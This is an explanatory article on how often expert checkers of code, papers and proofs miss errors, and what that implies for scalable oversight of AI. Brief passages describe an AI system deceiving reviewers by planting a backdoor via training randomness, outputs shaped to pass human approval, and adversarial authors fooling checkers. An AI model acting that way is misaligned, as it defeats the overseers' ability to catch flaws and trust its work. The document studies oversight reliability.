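# How often expert checkers catch errors in code, papers and proofs

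## What a miss rate is and how it is measured

In expert checking, a qualified person reads a finished piece of work and decides whether it is correct. Software companies inspect code before they release it, journals send manuscripts to referees, and mathematicians read one another's proofs. Researchers have been measuring how many errors checkers miss since at least the 1970s. They usually establish how many errors a piece of work contains, then count how many of those the checker reports.

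AI has given miss rates a new use, because people now judge a great deal of work that they could not have produced themselves, or not as quickly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, according to Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the problem of how an overseer with limited time and ability can judge a more capable system. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) stresses that the overseer may have to do this without being able to reproduce the system's reasoning. Many proposed solutions assume that checking is easier than producing, which is true in principle for some kinds of problem. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, give a reason to measure how well checking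 works. They argue that training an AI on human approval removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they don't. They don't measure this effect, but if they are right, miss rates from human work may be too low for AI work.

### Who checks, and what counts as passing

In a code inspection, the programmer's colleagues read the code to look for faults, usually before testing. Michael Fagan, who introduced the method at IBM in the 1970s, thought four was a good team size: a moderator, the code's author and two inspectors (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999, *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*). The inspectors read alone and then meet. For one warehouse-inventory system, this took 7.9 hours of preparation and 4.4 hours of meetings per thousand lines of code (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997, *Using Simulation to Build Inspection Efficiency Benchmarks for Development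 Projects*). Code normally passes once its author has fixed the faults the team listed. Second inspections are rare. In a survey at Hewlett-Packard, more than half of the respondents had never reinspected anything.

Journal refereeing is looser. An editor picks a few specialists, usually two or three, who read the manuscript separately and without pay, often for a few hours spread over several weeks. They rarely repeat the research themselves. They advise on novelty and importance as well as correctness, and the paper passes when the editor accepts it.

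A referee checking a mathematical proof works through the argument until convinced, which can take months. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, describe ordinary proofs as full of gaps and tacit assumptions, with small mistakes not infrequent. So a proof passes when experts believe that someone could fill the gaps. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, defines a formal proof as a sequence of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones. A computer can check every step of such a proof.

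People still have something to check after a computer has verified a proof. In November 2026 a committee of five experts examined OpenAI's computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. They focused on whether the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was a bit too weak to establish the announced result, so the committee had to write stronger tests, which the submission passed.

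### Misses, false alarms and shared errors

The miss rate is the share of the errors present that a checker fails to report. If a program contains 20 faults and an inspector reports 12 of them, the miss rate is 8/20, or 40%. El-Emam and Laitenberger cite a literature review in which software inspections found 57% of defects on average, so they missed 43%. The miss rate is hard to measure because the inspector's form lists only the faults reported, and nobody has a list of all the faults present.

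A false alarm is a reported error that is not an error. A miss rate means little without some count of false alarms, since a checker who rejects everything has a miss rate of zero. A checker who approves everything can look good too. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) point out that if one answer in ten is wrong, such a checker is right 90% of the time, so a useful checker has to beat 90%, not just chance. They were writing about language models, but the same arithmetic applies to referees.

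A shared error is one that the checker would probably have made too, if given the author's task. Suppose two programmers both believe that every fourth year is a leap year. One writes the calendar code and the other approves it, so the program wrongly treats 2100 as a leap year. The reviewer would not have caught the error by rereading the code. Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI systems to make "alien" mistakes, which reviewers miss because no person would have made them. In their example, an AI system doing research writes a test for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal) and gives the file a name that reveals to the model taking the test that it is being tested.

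### Three meanings of the verification–generation gap

The verification–generation gap is how much easier it is to check work than to produce it. "Easier" can mean that checking takes less time, takes less skill, or is right more often. People switch between these meanings, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Anyone who can check an answer can in theory also produce one, by proposing candidates and testing each until something passes. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes the difference between the two jobs to the time the search takes. Opening a combination lock is slow if you have to try every number and quick if someone gives you the right one. This argument assumes an exact test, such as whether the lock opens. A referee's opinion of a paper is only an approximate test.

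The claim about skill is that people can recognise good work they could not have made. Davidson and colleagues mention readers who see the brilliance of Shakespeare's prose but could never write it. Those readers are judging overall quality, and it is far from obvious that the same ability would let them find the one wrong step in a long argument.

Accuracy compares how often the same person or model is right when checking answers and when producing them. A language model may do better on "Is Paris the capital of France?" than on "What is the capital of France?" But accuracy can also be higher when producing. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) cites work in which language models were better at writing test oracles, the expected results against which a tester compares a program's output, than at telling which oracles were correct.

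It is quite possible to have the time advantage without any great accuracy. At the computer company ICL, inspections took only 6% of development effort and found 57.7% of the defects, Briand and colleagues report, so more than two fifths of the faults survived a very cheap check. In an experiment by Glenford Myers that they also summarise, 59 experienced professionals found on average 38% of the errors in a program. Now imagine a thousand-line program that took its author 100 hours to write. If checkers get through it in about 12 hours, as the warehouse figures suggest, and do as well as Myers's professionals, they will have worked eight times as fast as the author and missed 62% of the errors. (The limiting case is the checker who signs without reading, who is faster still.)

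### Counting the errors that were there

Researchers have four main ways of filling in the denominator, and each of them bends the miss rate.

To measure a miss rate by **planting errors**, the experimenter puts known errors into the work and counts how many the checker reports. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces the idea in software to Harlan Mills in 1972, and reports that by 1984 critics were arguing that planted faults are much easier to find than natural ones.

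Recent tests of AI reviewers support the critics, because an experimenter can run the same checker on both real and planted errors. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), twelve models reviewed code for 42 chip designs. They missed 28 of 504 real bugs, which language models had made while writing the code, and 9 of 504 planted bugs in the same designs. The planted bugs were typically a single swapped symbol. The difference was larger in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), which tested a system that withholds doubtful answers to database questions. Where detection depended on a model's judgement, the system withheld 70–90% of the answers with planted errors, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers a model had actually produced. The 70–90% figure overstates how well the system detected planted errors, because it was already withholding a third or more of the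 same answers before the errors were planted.

So planting tends to give a miss rate that is too low. Experimenters can also plant only the errors they recognise, which excludes any misconception held by everyone in the field.

Planting errors can also distort the count of false alarms. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) planted exactly five errors in each piece of work and counted any other error a reviewer reported as a false alarm, even if it was real and had been there from the start. El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich (1999) handled this better in *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections*. They gave 30 professionals at Bosch Telecom code with planted faults, and whenever someone reported a genuine fault that was not on the list, they added it and rechecked everyone's reports. Another remedy is to have the checker also read an unaltered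 copy, as *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) does with scientific papers. No method fully ensures that the mix of planted errors matches the mix in real work. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) spread 100 planted errors evenly over its categories, and acknowledges that nobody knows how common each category is in real papers.

**Using faults already known.** The experimenter gives a fresh checker a version of the work that still contains real faults somebody later found. For their 2001 comparison, Briand and colleagues used, among other documents, NASA specifications for satellite software with faults that later stages of development had exposed. The errors occurred naturally, which is an advantage over planting them. But the list of known faults omits any that everyone missed, so the measured miss rate again tends to be too low, and checkers who search where their predecessors searched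 look better than they are.

A checker can look worse than it is when it finds different errors from those on record. In *Active-SWE* (2026), human experts compared the valid bugs that AI coding agents reported with the bugs on record for the same software. Only 9.6% of the valid bugs from GPT-5.5 matched a recorded one, compared with 48% for Claude Opus 4.8. Scoring GPT-5.5 against the record alone would have excluded about nine in ten of its valid bugs or counted them as false alarms.

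**Auditing later.** The third way is to wait for testing and use to reveal more faults, then treat the total found by some later date as the number originally present. Fagan did this with a program at the insurer Aetna. After six months of use, 46 faults were known, of which inspections had caught 38, so the miss rate was 8/46, about 17%. This count leaves out faults that have not yet surfaced. If the program contained ten more, the inspectors had actually missed 18 of 56, or 32%. The measured rate therefore starts too low and can only rise as more faults are found. With published papers, there is also a bias towards too high a rate, because people prefer to audit work they already suspect.

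The last method, **capture–recapture**, needs no list. Zoologists estimate an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many of the marked ones turn up in a second catch. In software inspection, each reviewer counts as one catch. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) dates the method's arrival in that field to 1992.

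Say one reviewer finds 10 faults and another finds 8, with 5 in common. The second reviewer found 5 of the first one's 10, which is half. If that reviewer finds half of everything, then the 8 faults are half of the total, and the total is 16. In general the estimate is the first count times the second, divided by the overlap: 10 × 8 / 5 = 16. The same numbers laid out as a table:

| | Second reviewer found it | Second reviewer missed it |
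|---|---|---|
| First reviewer found it | 5 | 5 |
| First reviewer missed it | 3 | 3 (estimated) |

Together the reviewers found 13 different faults out of an estimated 16, so as a pair they missed an estimated 3, or about 19%. The formula divides by zero when the reviewers find no faults in common. For two reviewers, El-Emam and Laitenberger recommend a variant by Chapman, which adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result. Here it gives an estimated total of 15.5 faults.

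The estimate depends on the faults being equally easy to find. Suppose the program also contained 8 shared errors, meaning faults that neither reviewer could see. The counts would still be 10, 8 and 5, and the estimate 16, but the true total would be 24. The reviewers would have missed 11 of the 24, or 46%.

The faults need not be invisible for this to happen. Write p for the chance that the first reviewer finds a given fault, q for the chance that the second does, and N for the true total. If the reviewers work independently, the first finds about N × mean(p) faults, the second about N × mean(q), and the overlap is about N × mean(pq). The estimate is then roughly

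N × mean(p) × mean(q) / mean(pq).

When the same faults are hard for both reviewers, p and q rise and fall together, so mean(pq) is larger than mean(p) × mean(q) and the estimate is lower than N. The first reviewer finds mostly easy faults, and the second reviewer's success with those is a poor guide to their success with the rest.

El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated the size of this error for two equally good inspectors and a program with 30 faults. The typical estimate was about 3% too low when all the faults were easy, and 30% too low, or 21 faults, when a third of them were hard. In the second case the inspectors would find about 20 faults on average, so someone using the method would conclude that roughly one fault was left when there were ten.

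The estimate rises instead when reviewers specialise in different kinds of fault, because they find fewer faults in common. False alarms also raise it, because a second reviewer is unlikely to report the same nonexistent fault; *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) compares them to the ghost animals that genotyping errors create in wildlife surveys. In *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, Walia and Carver (2008) found that estimates for real requirements documents were too low after one inspection and too high after a second.

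The method's estimates are more often too low than too high. Briand and colleagues tried six versions of it on inspections by NASA professionals and found that they generally underestimated. With fewer than four inspectors, none of the six was accurate enough to rely on. Fagan's team has only two inspectors, and most journals use only two or three referees.

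## Theoretical reasons why checking may or may not be easier

The best-known argument that checking is easier than producing comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems take to solve. The argument concerns only time and covers only some problems.

### The argument from complexity theory

Suppose a delivery firm wants to know whether a van can make a round trip through 20 towns in under 1,000 kilometres. There are about 60 million billion possible round trips, and trying them all at a million a second would take nearly 2,000 years. Cleverer methods can manage 20 towns, but every known method that always gives the right answer becomes impractically slow as the number of towns grows. Checking a proposed route is much easier, because you only have to confirm that it visits every town and that its 20 distances add up to less than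 1,000 kilometres.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate, meaning extra information that makes the answer quick to check. "Quick" means that the checking time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as n² or n³. For example, if the question is whether any route through n cities is shorter than 1,000 kilometres, a route that short is a certificate. It can be checked quickly even though the number of possible routes grows faster than 2ⁿ. A certificate must also be impossible to fake, so if no route is shorter than 1,000 kilometres, no proposed route will pass the check.

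P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, in the same sense, without a certificate. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker who can solve the problem can ignore the certificate. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same. If they differ, some problems are easier to check than to solve, even with the best possible algorithm.

Most researchers think P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it since the question arose in 1971, as Maier notes in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (2026). The reasons for believing it are informal. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, mentions that many people have looked for fast solutions to the hardest problems in NP without finding any, and that a fast solution to any one would give fast solutions to everything in NP.

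AI systems have recently proved results that count both for and against checking being easier than solving. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, according to which the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in NP, grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. The new algorithm's running time is below exponential but still far above any fixed power of n (Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). A month later Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that his confidence in P ≠ NP fell from 97% to 95% after the October result and rose to 96% after the November one. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), still considers a proof either way "far out of reach". None of these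 results makes hard problems easier to solve in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that on any input small enough to fit in a computer's memory, OpenAI's algorithm just tries every possibility.

Even a proof that P ≠ NP would tell us little about how well referees and code inspectors find errors. The checking procedure in the definition of NP never makes a mistake. It always adds up the distances of a proposed route correctly, for example, so it doesn't describe a code inspector who misses 43% of the faults in a program. Most work also comes without a certificate that makes it quick to check. Researchers can't attach anything to a drug trial manuscript that would let a referee confirm in a few minutes that the drug works.

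Mathematical proofs are the closest thing to certificates that experts normally check. In October 2026 an OpenAI model settled a problem in number theory that had been open for decades, with an eight-page proof that the Oxford mathematician Ben Green then cut to five pages. An expert could check those five pages in a few hours, according to 新智元's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026). The article also quotes the number theorist Jared Duker Lichtman as saying that such proofs strongly suggest P ≠ NP. That seems too strong, because people's failure to find a short proof for decades doesn't show that finding it is hard for every possible algorithm. Other proofs are harder to check. Fortnow admits in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) to having given up on fully understanding several famous ones, even after hearing their authors explain them. Fortnow writes that "Sometimes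 you have to trust the authors", along with the other people who have hopefully read the paper.

### A problem for which producing is easier

John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), thinks people conclude too much from P versus NP. NP contains only problems whose answers are easy to check. So P ≠ NP would mean that some of these problems are harder to solve than to check, but it would imply nothing about problems outside NP.

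Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops. Writing one is easy, since a single line that prints "hello" will do. The checker must decide whether a given program halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program.

To see why, suppose somebody had written a perfect halting checker. You could then write a contrary program that reads the text of any program and uses the checker to find out whether that program would halt when run on its own text. The contrary program then runs forever if the answer is yes and halts if it is no. When run on its own text, the contrary program does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so there can't be a perfect checker.

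Less contrived programs can be just as hard to check. A program that searches the whole numbers for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, and halts if it finds one, would take a few minutes to write. But nobody knew whether such a program would halt until the theorem was proved, more than 350 years after Fermat stated it.

One commenter replied that Wentworth was comparing the easiest cases of producing with the hardest cases of checking. Suppose the task is to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall. You can do this by making a twelve-inch pile. Checking a pile that is 6.0000001 inches tall would take very precise instruments, and perhaps a definition of "tall", but you could ask for more sand instead. Similarly, if you ask for a program that halts and get one you can't understand, you can ask for another.

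This reply answers the halting example fairly well. A programmer who knows why a program halts can supply the reason along with the program, and the reason then serves as a certificate. Similarly, if you see only the product of two large primes, nobody knows a practical way to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors, but the check is easy if you also have the primes. Many websites likewise let users write comments in a simple formatting language but refuse raw HTML, because it is hard to verify that HTML is harmless.

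A drawback of sending work back is that some of it will have been correct. There may also be tasks that nobody, including the author, knows how to do in a way that is easy to check.

A more serious difficulty is that checkers can only send back what they know they don't understand. A comment under Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) distinguishes work that leaves the checker unsure from work the checker confidently misjudges. Asking for a clearer version takes care of the first kind. The commenter expected a good reviewer to be confidently wrong only rarely, but the professionals in Glenford Myers's experiment missed 62% of the errors in a program they had presumably felt able to read. Shared errors are especially likely to get through this way, because the checker has no reason to find the work unclear.

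Wentworth's own answer was that an author may be trying to fool the checker. Such an author will look for something that looks clearly fine but isn't, rather than submit a borderline case. The checker's method then has to work on every input the author might find, which is much more like solving the general halting problem than judging whether one ordinary program halts.

The commenter also gave everyday examples: reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it, and most people can tell whether a piece of software is useful to them without being able to write it. Wentworth replied that reviewing papers is easy only because nobody expects reviewers to find every problem, and that if the penalty for missing one were death, hardly anybody would feel competent to review. The commenter answered that if the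 penalty for including an error were death, nobody would feel competent to write a paper either. Wentworth also thought everyday cases were a biased sample, because people tend to delegate the jobs whose results they can check.

The everyday cases are quite good evidence about the time and skill that checking takes, but weak evidence about its accuracy. Cases of fraud that investigators caught with little effort don't show how much fraud they missed.

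### How alignment researchers state the claim

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed having AI systems do most alignment research while people concentrate on evaluating the results. His *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) calls "evaluation is easier than generation" a very general principle. Leike supports it with P versus NP and several observations. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could never play in. Shoppers can compare smartphones without being able to build one. Companies judge their employees' work in far less time than it takes to do it, and Leike argues that if they couldn't, promotions and firings would be more or less random.

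Leike's most quantitative example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Leike estimates that a paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write. Four reviews at three hours each take 12 hours. Yet when two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time.

That is good evidence that reviewing takes little work, but weaker evidence that it is accurate. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers, roughly the conference's usual acceptance rate, would agree on 62.5% of them. Committees can also agree because both overlooked the same mistake.

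Leike also lists exceptions. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether scrambled data is an encrypted picture of a dog. Food supplements often contain less of the active ingredient than the label promises, because buyers have no laboratory to test them in. An AI system could also deceive reviewers deliberately. If it controlled the random numbers used in training a model, it could plant a backdoor in the model, and a reviewer who had never heard of this trick would see nothing wrong with the training code. Leike thinks that when code is too dangerous to run before it is reviewed, rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

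Leike doesn't think these exceptions rule out the plan. A later talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, claims that academic research, including alignment research, is easier to evaluate than to produce. But Leike has acknowledged in a post on X that most alignment research "is not very crisp" and takes research taste to evaluate. The 2022 essay adds that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, someone who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else that they had. That would be bad, but it is no reason to think that evaluation is easier.

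Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, is the person most closely associated with the slogan "verification is easier than generation". Wentworth suspects that Christiano believes something stronger, that checking is generally easy, although other people in the discussion disputed this. Wentworth thinks checking is generally hard, and cites ordinary household goods as evidence. He argues that buyers who thoroughly research their keyboard, water bottle or fridge will usually discover a flaw they would have paid to avoid. The manufacturer had no reason to fix it, because buyers didn't know what to look for when they bought the product.

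Defenders of the slogan can accept all of this and still say that checking is easier than producing, because choosing a mediocre fridge is much easier than building a good one. Whether it is enough for checking to be easier depends on what the checker needs. A shopper is better off with a flawed fridge than with none, but someone deciding whether an AI system is safe to release needs to know how likely it is that the checkers missed a serious flaw. Knowing that the system was harder to build than to check doesn't help with that.

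### Proving work wrong and proving it right

In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler conjectured that it takes at least five fifth powers to add up to another fifth power. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin refuted this with a single line:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Anyone with a calculator can confirm the counterexample. If the conjecture had been true, no amount of such arithmetic would have proved it, because there would always have been more numbers to try.

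Checking has the same asymmetry, because one error is enough to show that a piece of work is wrong, but showing that it is right requires knowing that every step holds. In the van problem, a short route proves that one exists, but when there isn't one, nobody knows of a kind of proof that is always quick to check. Security researchers regularly face this asymmetry, since an attacker needs only one hole in a program, while the defender has to consider all of it.

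Checking a specific objection is easier than searching for errors from scratch, which offers some hope to people who want help with checking. Finding a security hole may take weeks, but once someone has described it, another programmer can often confirm it quickly, if necessary by carrying out the attack. The commenter who disagreed with Wentworth pointed to contests in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. The tricks are hard to spot but fairly easy to recognise once someone points them out. Researchers have since measured how much easier checking is with a specific objection in hand.

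Not every objection is easy to settle, however. Wentworth gives the example of a paper claiming that a certain protein mediates inflammation after skull surgery. A reader can look for signs of invented data or dubious statistics, but the paper alone doesn't contain enough information to show whether the result is correct. Confirming some objections also doesn't show that there are no others. A formal proof avoids this problem because it is a certificate for its final formal statement.

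### What length does to the odds

Since every step has to hold, long works are harder to get completely right than short ones. A simple model shows how much harder. Suppose a work has n steps, each with probability p of containing an error. A checker reads it and detects each error with probability d, and the author correctly fixes whatever the checker reports. An error survives in a given step only if the author made one and the checker missed it, which has probability p(1 − d). The chance that no error remains anywhere is therefore

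(1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ.

Here are the results if the author makes an error in one step out of a hundred:

| Number of steps | Chance of no errors, unchecked | After a checker who detects 70% | After a checker who detects 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 97% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 74% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 5% | 61% |

A checker who detects 70% of errors doubles the chance that a 100-step result is flawless. In a 1,000-step result, the same checker misses an average of three errors, so the work is almost certainly still wrong somewhere.

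A checker who misses 30% of errors lets the author write about 3.3 times as much (1/0.3) with the same chance of a flawless result, however long the work is. To keep that chance at 95%, the miss rate can be about 5% for a work of 100 steps but must fall to about 0.5% for one of 1,000. For a target chance T, the highest tolerable miss rate is roughly −ln(T)/(np), so a work ten times as long needs a checker who misses a tenth as large a share of errors.

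The model assumes that errors in different steps are independent and equally likely. Real errors cluster, since one misunderstanding can cause errors in a dozen steps and careful authors make fewer errors throughout their work. Clustering makes flawless work more common for the same average error rate. If half of all authors made no errors and the other half made them in 2% of steps, about 50% of checked 1,000-step works would be flawless, compared with 5% in the table.

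It also assumes that the checker's chance of detecting one error doesn't depend on whether they detected the others. If some errors are easier to see than others, the result of a single reading is the same as long as the average detection rate is 70%, but the result of a second reading can be very different. If each remaining error had a 70% chance of being caught on the second reading, rereading a 1,000-step work would raise the chance of a flawless result from 5% to 41%. But if the checker always catches the same 70% of errors and always misses the other 30% because they are shared errors, the chance stays at 5%.

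The model also assumes that every error is fatal, which is too pessimistic for most work. A small gap that any expert could fill doesn't ruin a proof, and a program can run for years with a bug in a feature nobody uses. The assumption that d stays constant as n grows is too optimistic, because there is evidence that checkers detect a smaller share of the errors in longer works.

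## Experiments on code inspection

In *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976), Fagan reported that inspections had found about two thirds of the errors in one software project and 82% in another. These rates are close to the 70% detection rate of the checker in the previous section. Later researchers gave teams of checkers documents containing faults that the researchers had already listed, and most teams missed more than half of them. Part of the difference comes from how the researchers counted errors.

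### The 1976 procedure

Fagan's teams inspected each program twice, first as a detailed design and then as code that compiled without errors. Each inspection had five steps and a team of about four people: a moderator, the program's designer, its coder, and a tester. The moderator was a competent programmer, preferably from an unrelated project.

1. **Overview.** The whole team hears an explanation of the design. Code inspections can skip this step.
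2. **Preparation.** Each member reads the work alone in order to understand it, at about 125 lines of code an hour. Members also study which kinds of error recent inspections found most often, and checklists of the clues that give those errors away. One item asks whether the program tests for the right condition, such as X = ON rather than X = OFF.
3. **Inspection.** The team meets. A reader, usually the coder, paraphrases the work piece by piece, covering all the logic and following every branch at least once. The others raise questions, and the team pursues each question only until it recognises an error. The moderator writes down the error's type and severity, and nobody looks for a solution.
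4. **Rework.** The designer or coder fixes the errors on the moderator's list.
5. **Follow-up.** The moderator makes sure that every error has been dealt with. If the fixes changed more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

Fagan expected the group meeting to find far more errors than the individual reading before it. He limited meetings to two hours, because teams found fewer errors after that, and allowed two meetings a day. At his rates for systems software, four people would spend nearly 60 person-hours reading and discussing a thousand lines of code, not including time to fix errors. Inspectors of ordinary business programs went four to six times faster.

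Three of the four members of the inspection team already knew the program from designing it, coding it or preparing to test it. This helped them follow the logic but also made shared errors likely. If the designer misread what the customer wanted and then explained the design to the coder and the tester, they may well have picked up the same misunderstanding.

### Why 82% is probably too high

Fagan's percentages are shares of the errors that anyone had found so far, which leaves out those that nobody had found yet.

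Inspections of a 4,439-statement program at Aetna caught 38 of the 46 known errors per thousand statements, or 82%. That is about 170 of some 200 errors in the whole program. Early testing found the rest, and acceptance testing and six months of use found no more. In systems software, inspections caught two thirds of the errors reported during development, a figure that leaves out any errors customers found later.

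A little algebra shows how far such figures can be from the true rate. Suppose inspectors detect a share d of all the errors, and later testing and use bring to light a share t of the ones they missed. Then the inspectors' share of the errors found so far is

d / (d + t(1 − d)).

Since t is at most 1, the apparent detection rate is never less than the true rate, d. If testing and use reveal half of what the inspectors missed, a true rate of 50% will appear to be 67%, and a true rate of 70% will appear to be 82%. These are almost exactly the two figures Fagan reported. Nobody knows what t was in either project, so the true rates could have been higher or lower than 50% and 70%.

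The formula also overstates the inspectors' detection rate when later testing and use miss errors. If testing and use reveal only a tenth of the errors the inspectors missed, inspectors who detect half will appear to detect 91%. The six months without reported errors at Aetna may mean that the program had hardly any errors left, or that its users rarely reached the parts that still had errors. If the tester and the designer made the same mistake, it could also get past both the inspection and the tests.

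In one of Fagan's comparisons at IBM, inspected code showed 38% fewer errors per thousand lines in later testing than code that had gone through walk-throughs, which are looser group discussions led by the work's author. This comparison doesn't require knowing the total number of errors, and it is decent evidence that inspections beat walk-throughs, but it doesn't show what share of the errors either method caught.

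### Three ways to read a requirements document

Adam Porter of the University of Maryland and Lawrence Votta of the telecommunications company Lucent gave many teams the same documents, whose faults they had already listed. They first tested 48 graduate students in computer science. *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections* reports how they then repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent.

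The participants worked in teams of three and read requirements documents, which set out what a program must do before anyone designs or codes it. One 24-page document described a system for monitoring the water level in a steam generator and had 42 known faults. The other, 31 pages long, described a car's cruise control and had 26. All the faults were in the original documents, or the experimenters had introduced them by accident while adapting the documents. The experimenters identified the faults by reading the documents, so the counts leave out any they missed.

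Each team used one of three reading methods. Ad hoc readers had only a description of the types of fault to look for. Checklist readers also had detailed questions taken from industrial checklists. In the scenario teams, each member followed a different step-by-step procedure for finding one class of fault: inconsistent data types, incorrect functions, or missing and ambiguous functions. Members read alone for up to two hours and then met for up to two more. Every team inspected both documents, but a team that had used scenarios on the first had to use them again on the second, because it might have carried the habit over into ad hoc or checklist reading.

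These are the shares of the known faults that teams had still missed after their meetings:

| Document | Method | Student teams | Professional teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water level | Ad hoc | 57% | 76% |
| Water level | Checklist | 59% | 83% |
| Water level | Scenarios | 43% | 57% |
| Cruise control | Ad hoc | 69% | 73% |
| Cruise control | Checklist | 76% | 85% |
| Cruise control | Scenarios | 55% | 67% |

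Individual teams varied even more than the averages. The best team, students using scenarios, found 74% of the faults in the water-level document. The worst, professionals using a checklist, found 3 of the 26 faults (12%) in the cruise-control document.

Scenarios helped both groups. Students who used them detected 51% of the faults, compared with 35% for the other two methods combined, and professionals detected 38% compared with 21%, even though the three scenarios covered only about half of the faults that the checklist did. Porter and Votta report in *What Makes Inspections Work?* that scenario readers found more of the class of fault they were assigned and no fewer of the others. Checklists, which Fagan had recommended, did not help the students, and the professionals did better without them.

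The professionals more likely did worse than the students because they were inexperienced with this kind of document than because students are better checkers. Most of each document was in a formal tabular notation that few companies used. The students were taking a course on formal methods, while the professionals, who were experts in developing software, had two short lectures on the notation. Each professional figure in the table also comes from only two teams. If inexperience does explain the difference, that would be a reason to worry about any expert who has to check work in an unfamiliar form.

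The experiment is better evidence about which reading method works best than about the miss rate in any particular company. Two hours is not much time for a document of 24 or 31 pages, and real inspectors usually know more about the product, but real requirements documents are usually much longer.

### An industrial trial of team size

*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) reports an experiment on a live project rather than in a classroom. Developers at Lucent were writing a compiler for the software that ran its telephone switches, and for 18 months the researchers randomly assigned an inspection method to each new piece of code. An inspection had one, two or four reviewers besides the code's author. Some pieces went to one team and others to two teams in separate sessions. In some of the two-session inspections, the author had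 to repair the defects the first team found before the second team started. The reviewers came from a pool of 11 experienced developers, although few had much experience with C++, the project's language.

In 88 inspections, the researchers found that single reviewers did worse than pairs, but that teams of four found no more defects than teams of two. Two teams of two did no better than one team of four. Repairing the code between sessions made no clear difference to detection, and for two-person teams it doubled the typical time to finish an inspection, from 10 working days to 20. Total hours rose with the number of reviewers.

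The trial could not measure a miss rate because nobody knew how many defects the code contained. Team sizes were assigned at random, so they can still be compared fairly as long as each size got code with about the same number of defects on average. Porter and colleagues considered using capture–recapture to estimate the total number of defects, but decided against it because reviewers often found completely different defects.

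In the typical inspection, no two reviewers found the same defect. At most one reviewer can therefore have found more than half of the defects, because any two who did would have found at least one in common.

It also makes the result for teams of four puzzling, because if reviewers find different defects, four should find more than two. Porter and colleagues noticed that larger teams threw out more of the reported problems at their meetings, and suggested that some of those may have been real. A modest benefit from the extra reviewers could also easily have been missed by chance, since there were only 13 inspections with a single team of four, against 26 with a single pair, and the number of defects varied a lot from one piece of code to the next.

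Only 13% of the problems that reviewers listed while reading alone were defects that would affect how the program worked. About half led to no change, and the rest concerned style or ease of maintenance. The code's author therefore had to consider about four false alarms for every real defect.

### What meetings add and lose

Before this trial, Votta had studied design inspections at AT&T, then Lucent's parent company, and found that only about 5% of the faults were first discovered at the meeting. McCarthy, Porter and colleagues write in *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives* that if an inspection found 20 faults, somebody already knew about 19 of them when the meeting began. In the compiler trial, about 30% of the faults were first discovered at the meeting. Many of those meetings found nothing new, while in others as many as 80% of the faults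 were new.

Reviewers can also lose faults in meetings. The others may talk a reviewer out of a fault found while reading alone, or the reviewer may be unable to reconstruct what was wrong. In the experiment with requirements documents, Porter and Votta measured the faults gained and lost in meetings as percentages of all known faults. The professionals gained 5.0% and lost 6.7%, and the students gained 3.9% and lost 7.2%. On average, teams had slightly fewer faults after their meetings than before, though the net loss was too small to distinguish from zero.

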